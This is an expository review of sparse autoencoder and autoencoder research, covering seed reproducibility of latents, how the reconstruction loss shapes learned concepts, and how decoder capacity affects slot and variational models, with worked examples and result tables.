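*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2024) relaxes the requirement that the decoder sum the blocks' contributions. Its premise is that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do. Moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, while moving the whole car leaves the street intact. Different concepts can still interact, as when a cylinder casts a reflection on a nearby cube, but both objects remain recognisable.

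They measure the complexity of an interaction by derivatives of the function that generates the data. Two blocks, or slots, do not interact if they never affect the same pixel. They interact at most to first order if both can affect the same pixel but neither changes how that pixel depends on the other, so that all second derivatives involving both are zero. More generally, they interact at most to order n if all mixed derivatives of order n + 1 are zero. The principle requires that, for some n, different slots interact at most to order n and no slot can be split into two parts that interact at most to order n.

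Additive decoders are the case n = 1. Brady and colleagues proved that slots are identifiable for n = 0, 1 and 2, again under extra conditions on the derivatives and the training data. At n = 2 the decoder may include products of latents from different slots, so it can represent some interactions that a sum can't.

Enforcing the condition exactly is too expensive for large images, so they approximate it. Their decoder is a transformer in which each pixel draws information from the slots according to a set of weights, and one penalty discourages a pixel from drawing on several slots at once. A second penalty, taken from variational autoencoders, discourages the use of more latents than necessary. They tested both on two sets of synthetic scenes, scoring the extent to which each pixel depended on a single slot (higher is better, averages over three seeds):

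| Penalties | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| Interaction only | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Unneeded latents only | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| Both | 95.0 | 83.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty that limits the latents. The theory calls for both penalties, but adding the interaction penalty to the first raised scores by only two to four points, and using it alone didn't help on CLEVR6. A model with an architecture designed for separate objects scored 91.4 and 95.3.

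### When sparsity leaves a tie

SAEs usually have linear decoders, so these theorems don't apply to them, and sparsity has to single out one set of concepts instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives a simple case in which sparsity fails to do this. Suppose every input lies along one direction, x = av, where v has length 1 and a is positive. The obvious dictionary has v as an atom and codes each input as a.

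Now take a direction u at right angles to v and form two atoms, each 60 degrees away from v:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

Their sum is v, because the parts along u cancel, so the code (a, a) rebuilds every input exactly. A different perpendicular direction u′ gives another pair that also rebuilds every input exactly. If u and u′ are at right angles, the cosine similarity between atoms from different pairs is only 0.25. (Cosine similarity is 1 for atoms that point the same way and 0 for atoms at right angles.) With three or more dimensions, there are infinitely many such pairs.

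The single atom is sparser, but a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest latents, does not reward using fewer than k, so with k = 64 it does not favor one atom over two. An L1 penalty does favor the single atom, because its total activity is a, while the tilted pair's is 2a.

Activations in the middle layers of language models can come close to this case. A few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, so the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the ten models tested. The researchers trained SAEs on these models with different seeds and counted a latent as shared if the other SAE had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the language model's predictions.

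In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 latents chosen at random. The mismatch was mainly due to a group of 38 to 106 latents per model that were partly aligned with the first principal component. At most 2.6% of this group recurred.

The 60-degree example also shows why such latents can seem important. If d₁ is removed, nothing cancels the component of d₂ along u, so the reconstruction gains an error in a direction where the data don't vary. Removing both atoms would cause no error along u. The damage from deleting one latent can therefore come from a broken cancellation rather than a lost concept. In four models, removing only the part of each latent's contribution orthogonal to the principal component reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

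Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective increased the shared fraction of important latents, as the argument predicts. On GPT-2, the shared fraction of the 50 most important latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Gao and colleagues had dropped this penalty because it shrinks active latents, but it also had this benefit.

The principal component explains only part of the disagreement. Removing it before training and adding it back afterwards made the most important latents much more reproducible in the affected models, but the shared fraction of the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

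### How far do different seeds agree?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had measured this disagreement earlier with a stricter test. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

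Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained from different random seeds on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of latents unique to one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

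At least some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. An interpretable latent found in one run may therefore be missing from the next.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima, where training can settle. Their results are consistent with training failing to find the best dictionary, but also with several dictionaries being exactly tied. Longer training increased the overlap, as expected if some runs had stopped before reaching a better solution. SAEs with an L1 penalty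 also agreed more than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity, which fits the idea that the penalty breaks ties.

Some latents are much more reproducible than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for the stable ones. Removing stable latents also harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even four times as many.

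This can be reconciled with the finding that the most important latents are the least reproducible, because that pattern holds only for roughly the top 150 latents. Over whole dictionaries, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents, in which a few dozen unusual ones would rarely make much difference.

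Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same region of activation space, but that each run learns different atoms within it, as in the rotation example. Their evidence is suggestive. The unstable atoms have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so two unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Stronger evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run was almost as good at recognising them in another.

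If many dictionaries reconstruct equally well, choosing between them requires a criterion other than the loss. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) propose using human-labelled concepts as a partial check. They test whether a few SAE atoms, added in non-negative amounts, can reproduce the directions that a supervised model learned for those concepts. The SAE can still find concepts outside the labelled set, but the check needs labels, which autoencoders were supposed to avoid.

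### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that there is a single right dictionary. They assume that a model builds each representation from a fixed set of M "atomic features", with at most K active for any input, and that no combination of a few feature directions comes close to cancelling out.

If the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, their first theorem shows that no other dictionary of the same kind can describe every input exactly with the same M and K, except by reordering the features. No such dictionary can do so with fewer than K active atoms, and one with fewer than M atoms in total must sometimes use at least 2K active ones.

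Peng and colleagues explain this with an analogy. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". This vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree would take two words instead of one.

The 60-degree example doesn't contradict the theorem. The tilted pair uses more atoms than v alone, and more of them at once, so it isn't economical in this sense, and TopK training doesn't require it to be.

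Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M and never reconstruct perfectly, so the more useful result is the second theorem, which the researchers call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features rarer than the m-th most common. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The SAE's error must be within a fixed factor of the best possible, its sparsity limit must match K, and any two features must sometimes occur apart. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

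The guarantee covers only a modest share of the features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of m. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the atoms for one model and 69.4% for the other had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. More common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms, while at most 15% of principal components were shared across collections. Some of those collections overlapped, which would raise the agreement for both atoms and principal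 components.

The theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear as an SAE grows and later return. In a 512-latent SAE, one latent for the prefix "a" detected 88–100% of the examples in each of four groups, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the broad latent still detected every "ah" example but only 24–39% of the other three groups, and more specific latents covered the rest. With 131,072 latents, the broad latent again detected 93–100%. However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents per input, and the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same number of active latents. Too tight a sparsity limit may therefore explain the dip better than SAE size does.

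These results are good evidence that some directions don't depend on the size of the SAE or the exact choice of training text. They don't show that the directions are the ground-truth features, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the uniqueness theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. The three tests also don't isolate the effect of the seed, and they use vectors for whole texts, while Paulo and Belrose studied activations for individual tokens.

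The recovery principle is still compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents. In the square-root example, the theorem guarantees twice as many features for an SAE four times as large, but they make up half as large a share of its dictionary. The theorem doesn't cover the rest, so two larger SAEs trained from different seeds could share more features in total even though most of their latents differ.

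## How does the choice of reconstruction loss change what the concepts encode?

When a code is too small to record everything about its input, what it leaves out depends on the reconstruction loss. Most of the autoencoders described so far use squared error, which treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the properties a person cares about.

### Squared error rewards variance

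Suppose each input has two independent coordinates with mean 0. The first has a variance of 9 and is irrelevant to the label, like the brightness of a photograph's background. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the label. A linear autoencoder can store only one number per input.

If it stores the first coordinate, the decoder's best guess for the second is always 0. The average squared error is then 1 out of a total variance of 10, so the explained variance is 0.9. If it stores the second coordinate instead, the error is 9 and the explained variance is 0.1. Mixing the two doesn't help. A code that records the input's position along a direction at angle θ to the first axis has an average error of

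1 + 8 sin²θ

which is lowest at θ = 0. Training therefore favours a code that explains 90% of the variance and carries no information about the label.

This preference depends on the units. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 raises its variance to 16, and the best code then stores it, although the data contain exactly the same information as before. Weighting the errors has the same effect:

(x₁ − x̂₁)² + w(x₂ − x̂₂)²

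When w is greater than 9, the best code stores the second coordinate. Many alternatives to plain squared error amount to choosing such weights, usually using a trained network. The same problem affects written descriptions of activations, where a false detail adds little to the loss if it barely changes the rebuilt vector.

### What pixel variance leaves out

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) shows that real images have a similar problem. Balestriero and LeCun computed the principal components of the pixels in TinyImageNet, removed some from every image, and trained a classifier on what remained. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy with the highest-variance components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance components, which account for 20%.

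The comparison shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the pixel variance and still miss much of what distinguishes the classes. It doesn't show that a single low-variance component is more informative than a high-variance one. The variance of natural images falls roughly exponentially from one component to the next, so the bottom 20% of the variance is spread over far more components than the top 90%.

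How much of the information needed for classification reconstruction misses depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun derived a measure of how much of the label structure a linear model can recover from the first k principal components. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification were well aligned even when k was 20% of the number of input values. For TinyImageNet, alignment rose only in proportion to k, so full alignment required a code as large as the image. Backgrounds, finer-grained classes and higher resolution made the mismatch worse.

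A larger code can hold both kinds of information, but it may be impossible to tell from the reconstruction error whether it does. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction and classification competed in VisCoIN, but in this experiment the classification loss did not visibly worsen reconstruction. Balestriero and LeCun attribute this to the low-variance components, which can matter a great deal for the label but hardly affect the error.

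### Hiding pixels and adding noise

Corrupting the input and training the autoencoder to reconstruct the clean version can change what the code represents, depending on the type of corruption. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for linear models, adding equal Gaussian noise to every pixel does not affect how well the code supports any supervised task.

The two-coordinate example shows why. If noise of variance s² is added to a coordinate of variance v, the best linear reconstruction recovers

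v² / (v + s²)

of the coordinate's variance. With s² = 1, this is 8.1 for the irrelevant coordinate and 0.5 for the relevant one. The first remains ahead at every noise level, so a one-number code still stores it.

Masking, which hides parts of the image, can change the order. Suppose the relevant property appears in two coordinates, x₂ = x₃, while x₁ is still independent of both. If training hides one coordinate at a time and computes the loss only on that coordinate, x₂ and x₃ can be predicted from each other, but x₁ can't be predicted from either. Storing the relevant property therefore lowers the loss, while storing x₁ doesn't, despite its larger variance.

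Masking works only if the relevant property is the one that different parts of the image share. A smooth background is also easy to predict from its surroundings. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but most masks made it worse on a set of handwritten Arabic digits. The best mask size also varied between datasets and is hard to choose without knowing the task.

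Later work shows that pixel reconstruction can nevertheless produce very good features. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a masked autoencoder called Pixio on 2 billion web images (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*). They hid blocks of 4 × 4 patches because a model can fill in a single missing patch by copying from its neighbours. They also used a deeper decoder so that the encoder would not have to use its last layers for pixel detail.

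They then froze the encoder and trained a small network on top of it to estimate the distance to each point in indoor photographs. Pixio's typical error was 0.268, compared with 0.320 for DINOv3, a leading model trained without pixel reconstruction, and 0.465 for an earlier masked autoencoder. Pixio also matched or beat DINOv3 on most tests of 3D reconstruction and of dividing an image into labelled regions.

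So "uninformative" is too strong a word for features learned from pixels in general. But the tests differ, because depth affects pixels across the whole image, whereas the difference between two classes may affect only a few. Yang and colleagues also deliberately focused on tasks that need detail. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for linear models: reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding, which compares codes without a decoder, is preferable when they are strong.

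### Comparing features instead of pixels

A perceptual loss passes the original and the rebuilt image through a fixed, pretrained network φ and compares the features it computes:

‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖²

An error now matters only as far as it changes these features. Suppose φ shrinks the irrelevant coordinate to a sixth of its size and leaves the relevant one alone. Their variances become 0.25 and 1, so the best one-number code stores the relevant coordinate. This code explains 80% of the variance of the features but only 10% of the variance of the original data.

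*Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (2020) reports that codes trained with perceptual loss supported better predictions than codes trained on pixel error in all three tasks it examined. *Pretraining Image Encoders without Reconstruction via Feature Prediction Loss* (2020) trains the decoder D to predict the features φ(x) directly from the code z instead of rebuilding the image. The loss is ‖φ(x) − D(z)‖², so the decoder does not need to produce colours or textures that φ discards.

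Using features as the reconstruction target made an especially large difference for models that divide an image into slots, one per object. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduces DINOSAUR, whose decoder reconstructs the features of each image patch from DINO, a network pretrained without labels. These features are fairly uniform within an object, so the slots need not encode much of the variation in its colour and texture.

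Two experiments separate the effect of the reconstruction target from that of the encoder. A model trained to reconstruct pixels divided real photographs into stripes instead of meaningful objects, even with a pretrained DINO encoder. When the target was DINO features, an encoder trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained one. The improvement in finding objects therefore came mainly from the target.

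The choice of pretrained network mattered less. The researchers scored how well the model's grouping of pixels matched the true objects in COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, with 100 as a perfect score. The model scored 40.4 to 40.9 when its targets were features from any of three networks trained without pixel reconstruction. It scored 37.7 with features from a masked autoencoder, which learns by predicting pixels, but these features did as well as the others on a second measure. So features learned by predicting pixels can be a good target even where the pixels themselves are a poor one.

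The disadvantage is that if the pretrained network φ doesn't distinguish two kinds of object, the loss doesn't train the concepts to distinguish them either.

### Using the rest of the network

When the aim is to explain a particular network, the network itself can determine which errors matter. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, trained autoencoders on the activations of image classifiers with two reconstruction losses. Write a for an activation, â for its rebuilt version and r for the remaining layers, which turn an activation into class probabilities. The losses are

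shallow loss = ‖a − â‖₁

deep loss = KL(r(a) ‖ r(â))

The shallow loss adds up the absolute errors in the activation. The deep loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the classifier originally gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rebuilt activation changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same, however different the activations are. In the two-coordinate example, if the classifier used only the second coordinate, the deep loss would be 0 with a code that explains 10% of the variance.

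Harradon and colleagues gave the deep loss a much larger weight than the shallow one. They argued that tolerating small changes in the activations would leave the autoencoder freer to learn interpretable concepts. A third group of loss terms encouraged such concepts by favouring sparse, independent and spatially smooth codes. They trained three or four autoencoders per classifier, starting with the one nearest the input and inserting each into the network before training the next.

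In a pedestrian detector, one concept seemed to follow a person's outline and another the feet. In experiments that set concepts to zero, the outline concept had an estimated average effect of 0.097 on the classification, and the feet concept only 0.0007. So even a heavily weighted deep loss doesn't ensure that every concept has much effect on the output. The researchers didn't compare their concepts with ones learned from the shallow loss alone, so the claim that the deep loss makes concepts more interpretable is untested here.

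### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, applied a similar idea to language models and compared three losses directly. All three include an L1 penalty on the code. The rest of the loss is:

- **Local:** ‖a − â‖², the usual squared error at the SAE's own layer.
- **End-to-end:** the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next token with the original activation and with the rebuilt one.
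- **End-to-end with later layers:** the same KL divergence, plus the average squared error in the activations of all later layers.

For the second and third losses, each training step replaces the activation with the SAE's output, runs the rest of the language model, and updates only the SAE's weights.

The researchers trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and chose three from layer 6 that increased the model's cross-entropy, the standard measure of next-token prediction error, by similar amounts. The unmodified model's cross-entropy was 3.139. The last column gives the average length of the reconstructed activation relative to the original, excluding the first token of each text.

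| Loss | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in cross-entropy | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE needed less than half as many active latents as the local one. Some of this advantage comes from the end-to-end loss itself, which trains the SAE to match the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues accept this, arguing that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible.

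The relative lengths show that the end-to-end loss doesn't require the code to preserve an activation's length. GPT-2 rescales an activation before each later layer uses it, so an activation at 31% of its original length can still lead to similar predictions. Squared error would penalise this shrinkage heavily.

Layer 10 has a direction that resembles the irrelevant coordinate in the example. It is the activations' first principal component, and its largest values occur at the first token. At other positions, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component in this direction with values from unrelated text. This changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading components. The local SAE reproduced the direction faithfully. The SAE trained with later layers reproduced it closely at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 with the original)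 but much less closely elsewhere (0.262). In a map of both dictionaries, one cluster of latents pointing partly away from this direction contained 593 from the local SAE and 2 from the other.

However, matching only the predictions constrains the code too little. If the later layers used only the sum of two coordinates, the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) would give the same predictions. The purely end-to-end SAE reproduced later activations much less accurately than the local SAE, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. The end-to-end SAE also learned different latents from different random seeds, while the other two kinds of SAE were more consistent. Adding the errors at later layers to the loss made the computations more like the original model's, but required about nine more active latents.

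The change of loss did not make the latents harder to interpret. When L0 was similar, machine-written descriptions predicted the latents' activity about equally well for local SAEs and SAEs trained with later layers. When the SAEs harmed the model's predictions by a similar amount, those trained with later layers scored higher in two of the three layers tested. They also seemed to make fewer fine distinctions. The local SAE had separate latents for "led by", "killed by" and "posted by", while the SAE trained with later layers had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts.

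### A short correction at the end of training

End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of it may be unnecessary. Karvonen first trained SAEs with squared error, then switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

The factor α is the current squared error divided by the current KL divergence, so both terms have the same size. This brief fine-tuning reduced the harm to the language model's predictions by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, at three of four sparsity levels, it matched or beat training with the combined loss from the start. It did worse at the strictest limit, 20 active latents.

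If squared error had led the SAE to learn mostly the wrong latents, a short correction should not have been enough. Karvonen also found that adding only a rank-2 matrix to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement. Much of the harm that end-to-end training avoids therefore seems to come from a simple error that is easy to correct.

The effects on the latents were mixed. On SAEBench, a set of SAE tests, fine-tuning made SAEs with an L1 penalty better at isolating known concepts in single latents but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout scored lower on several tests than those trained on squared error, though their prediction losses were similar. Karvonen suggests that the combined-loss SAEs might be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret.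 Another possible reason is that end-to-end training has to process neighbouring tokens together, whereas local training can shuffle them.

Relevance can also enter after training. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep squared error as the reconstruction loss but use the language model's prediction loss to decide which latents to carry over to the next training run. For each token, a latent's score is

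|zⱼ × (g · dⱼ)|

where zⱼ is the latent's value, dⱼ is its atom scaled to length 1, and g is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the activation. A latent scores highly if it is strongly active in a direction to which the predictions are sensitive.

After each run, they kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze their encoder weights and retrained everything else. Seven rounds produced a core of 197 latents. A new SAE given this core kept using it during training, while an SAE given a random core of the same size almost stopped using that core, so the selected latents are useful for reconstruction as well as prediction. SAEs built around the selected core improved on several SAEBench tests, but their latents became much harder to describe at the strictest sparsity levels.

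### Predicting what a layer does

A transcoder changes the target instead of the measure of error. It receives the input of one component of a network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and predicts the block's output through a sparse code. Its loss is

‖MLP(x) − f(x)‖²

The code can leave out anything in the input that doesn't affect the block's output. If the block used only the second coordinate in the example, the first would no longer matter, however large its variance. But the loss is still a squared error, so the code must still predict well any direction in which the block's output varies greatly, even if no later layer uses that direction.

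Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with SAEs trained to rebuild the outputs of the same blocks. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The table shows how accurately machine-written descriptions predicted which texts would activate a latent. It also shows the percentage increase in the original model's prediction loss when the output of the SAE or skip transcoder replaced the block's output. Every SAE and skip transcoder used 32 active latents.

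| Model | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The two improvements seem to have different causes. On Pythia-160M, a transcoder without the skip path reached 78.7% accuracy, so most of the gain in interpretability came from the new target. But its loss increase was 1.23%, slightly larger than the SAE's, which suggests that the skip path caused the better predictions.

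Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, although the measurements were noisy. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. The skip path also lets the latents leave out whatever part of the block's behaviour a linear map can reproduce, so even perfect descriptions of all the latents would not explain that part.

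## What happens when the decoder is too powerful or too weak?

The skip path in a transcoder lets the latents omit anything that a linear map can supply. Other decoders can also supply information that the latents then omit. For example, if every image in a dataset has a white border, the decoder can store the border in its weights. Decoder capacity is the amount of structure that a decoder can supply independently of the code. If the decoder has too much capacity, the code may describe very little, or a single part of it may describe everything. With too little, the code has to hold details unrelated to the intended concepts.

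### A decoder that doesn't need the code

Some decoders produce the data one part at a time and predict each part from the code and the parts before it. A text decoder, for example, can work through a sentence word by word. During training it receives the true earlier words rather than its own guesses. The probability it gives to the whole input is

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | x₁, z) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, z)

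By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over the data can be written as a product of the probabilities of each part given the earlier parts, without the code z. A powerful enough decoder that uses the earlier parts to predict each part could therefore model the data perfectly without z.

In a variational autoencoder, using the code also has a cost. The loss is the average of

−log p(x | z) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

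where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the input x, and p(z) is the prior. The KL term is zero for every input only if the encoder always returns the prior, in which case the code carries no information. This failure is known as posterior collapse, and *λ-VAE* (2026) still describes variational autoencoders as prone to it.

Suppose the data are four-bit strings, either 0000 or 1111 with equal probability. The table gives the total loss in bits for two kinds of decoder.

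| Decoder predicts each bit from | Code unused | Code stores the repeated bit |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | 4 | 1 |
| The code and the earlier bits | 1 | 1 |

Storing the bit adds 1 to the KL term. For the decoder that has only the code, this lowers the reconstruction loss by 4. The other decoder can copy the first bit to the remaining three, so storing the bit lowers its reconstruction loss by only 1, and the total loss is the same whether or not the code stores the bit.

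Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, showed that in practice the tie goes against the code. The average loss is at least

H(data) + average of KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

where H(data) is the entropy of the data, the lowest loss any model can reach, and p(z | x) is the exact distribution of codes that the prior and decoder imply for x. Real encoders only approximate that distribution, so using the code adds a cost. If the code is unused, both distributions equal the prior and the extra cost disappears. Even perfect training would then leave the code empty.

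Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) had already encountered this problem with text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, and attributed more of it to training. Early in training, the code is mostly noise, so the decoder improves faster by relying on the previous words. Once the decoder relies on them, the encoder receives almost no training signal. In most of their runs, the KL term fell to zero.

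They tried two remedies. One gradually raised the weight of the KL term from zero to one. The other, word dropout, weakened the decoder by replacing some of the earlier words with a marker for an unknown word. With these remedies, the autoencoder had a test loss of 101, of which only 2 came from the KL term. An ordinary language model had a loss of 100. When they removed all the earlier words, the language model's loss rose to 135 and the autoencoder's to 125, with a KL term of 15. The code therefore held more information, and was more useful, when the decoder could not see the earlier words.

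A decoder can also leave the code unused because it treats too much of the data as noise. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives a threshold for decoders that output the centre of a bell curve. Collapse occurs when the curve's variance exceeds the data's variance in their most variable direction. In the earlier example, where the coordinates have variances 9 and 1, collapse occurs once the curve's variance passes 9.

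### Using the decoder's limits to choose the concepts

Chen and colleagues chose what the code describes by limiting what the decoder receives. Their decoder predicts each pixel from the code and a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window is usually enough to continue a texture but not to work out the shape of a large object, so the code can leave out texture but has to describe the shape. A decoder that receives only a low-resolution version of the earlier pixels should instead leave fine detail to the code.

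Other remedies do not weaken the decoder. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes "free bits", which switch off the KL penalty for any latent whose KL term is below a threshold. This lets each latent carry a minimum amount of information but does not determine what that information is about. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) instead adds an auxiliary target to be reconstructed from the code, so that even a very powerful decoder benefits from using the code.

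The same tie doesn't arise in an autoencoder without a KL term. In the four-bit example, storing the bit would lower the loss from 1 to 0, with no penalty. The slot models below have no KL penalty on their slots. When their decoders are too powerful, the code still carries information, but it may no longer be divided into objects.

### How a slot decoder draws an image

Many slot models use an encoder called Slot Attention, which starts from a random vector for each slot and refines these vectors over several rounds. In each round, the attention weights for each image location add up to one across the slots, so a location that belongs mostly to one slot contributes little to the others.

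Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, describes the usual decoder, the spatial broadcast decoder. It treats each slot separately until the last step:

1. Copy the slot's vector to every position on a grid the size of the image.
2. Attach the horizontal and vertical coordinates to each copy.
3. Run a small network over the grid to produce a colour and a mask score at every position.
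4. At each position, turn the slots' mask scores into weights that add up to one, and average the colours using these weights.

For pixel i and K slots, the last step is

x̂ᵢ = m₁ᵢc₁ᵢ + m₂ᵢc₂ᵢ + … + m_Kᵢc_Kᵢ

A mixture decoder makes a separate picture from each slot and adds the pictures together, using a mask to weight each picture's pixels. If one slot gives a pixel the brightness 1.0 with a weight of 0.9, and another gives 0.5 with a weight of 0.1, the result is 0.95. Mixture decoders resemble the additive decoders that Lachapelle and colleagues studied, except that each mask depends on all the slots.

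The formula doesn't require one object per slot. A single slot could draw the whole image with a weight of 1 everywhere. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) explains why this doesn't usually happen with a simple decoder. For example, an image might contain a white ball with brightness 1.0 and a grey ball with brightness 0.5. If each ball has its own slot, the network can return a constant colour for each slot and let the mask provide the outline. If one slot describes both balls, the colour has to change from 1.0 to 0.5 somewhere between them, at a position that varies from image to image. Small networks tend to learn constant and gradually changing functions first, so separate slots are easier to learn.

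Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the spatial broadcast decoder with a more powerful convolutional network, while keeping the encoder and the mixing formula the same. Single slots then captured several objects, and in some cases one slot modelled the entire scene. They report example images but no score, so it is hard to tell how often the separation failed. Still, the result indicates that the simple decoder's limits were helping to separate the objects.

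### What happened with transformer decoders

The DINOSAUR model reconstructs pretrained features instead of pixels. One version uses a transformer decoder that predicts the features patch by patch from the slots and the earlier patches. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, the researchers trained this version on COCO photographs with different feature grids. They measured grouping with the same score used earlier to compare reconstruction targets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

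| Patches to reconstruct | Numbers per patch | Grouping score |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 768 | 13.1 |
| 441 | 768 | 20.1 |
| 196 | 768 | 35.8 |
| 784 | 384 | 34.3 |

With the largest grid, the model used only one or two slots for the whole image. With fewer patches or a smaller feature vector per patch, the slots represented objects again. The researchers attribute the failure to the decoder's high capacity, which let it reconstruct the features well from only a few slots. The loss curves showed no sign of unstable training.

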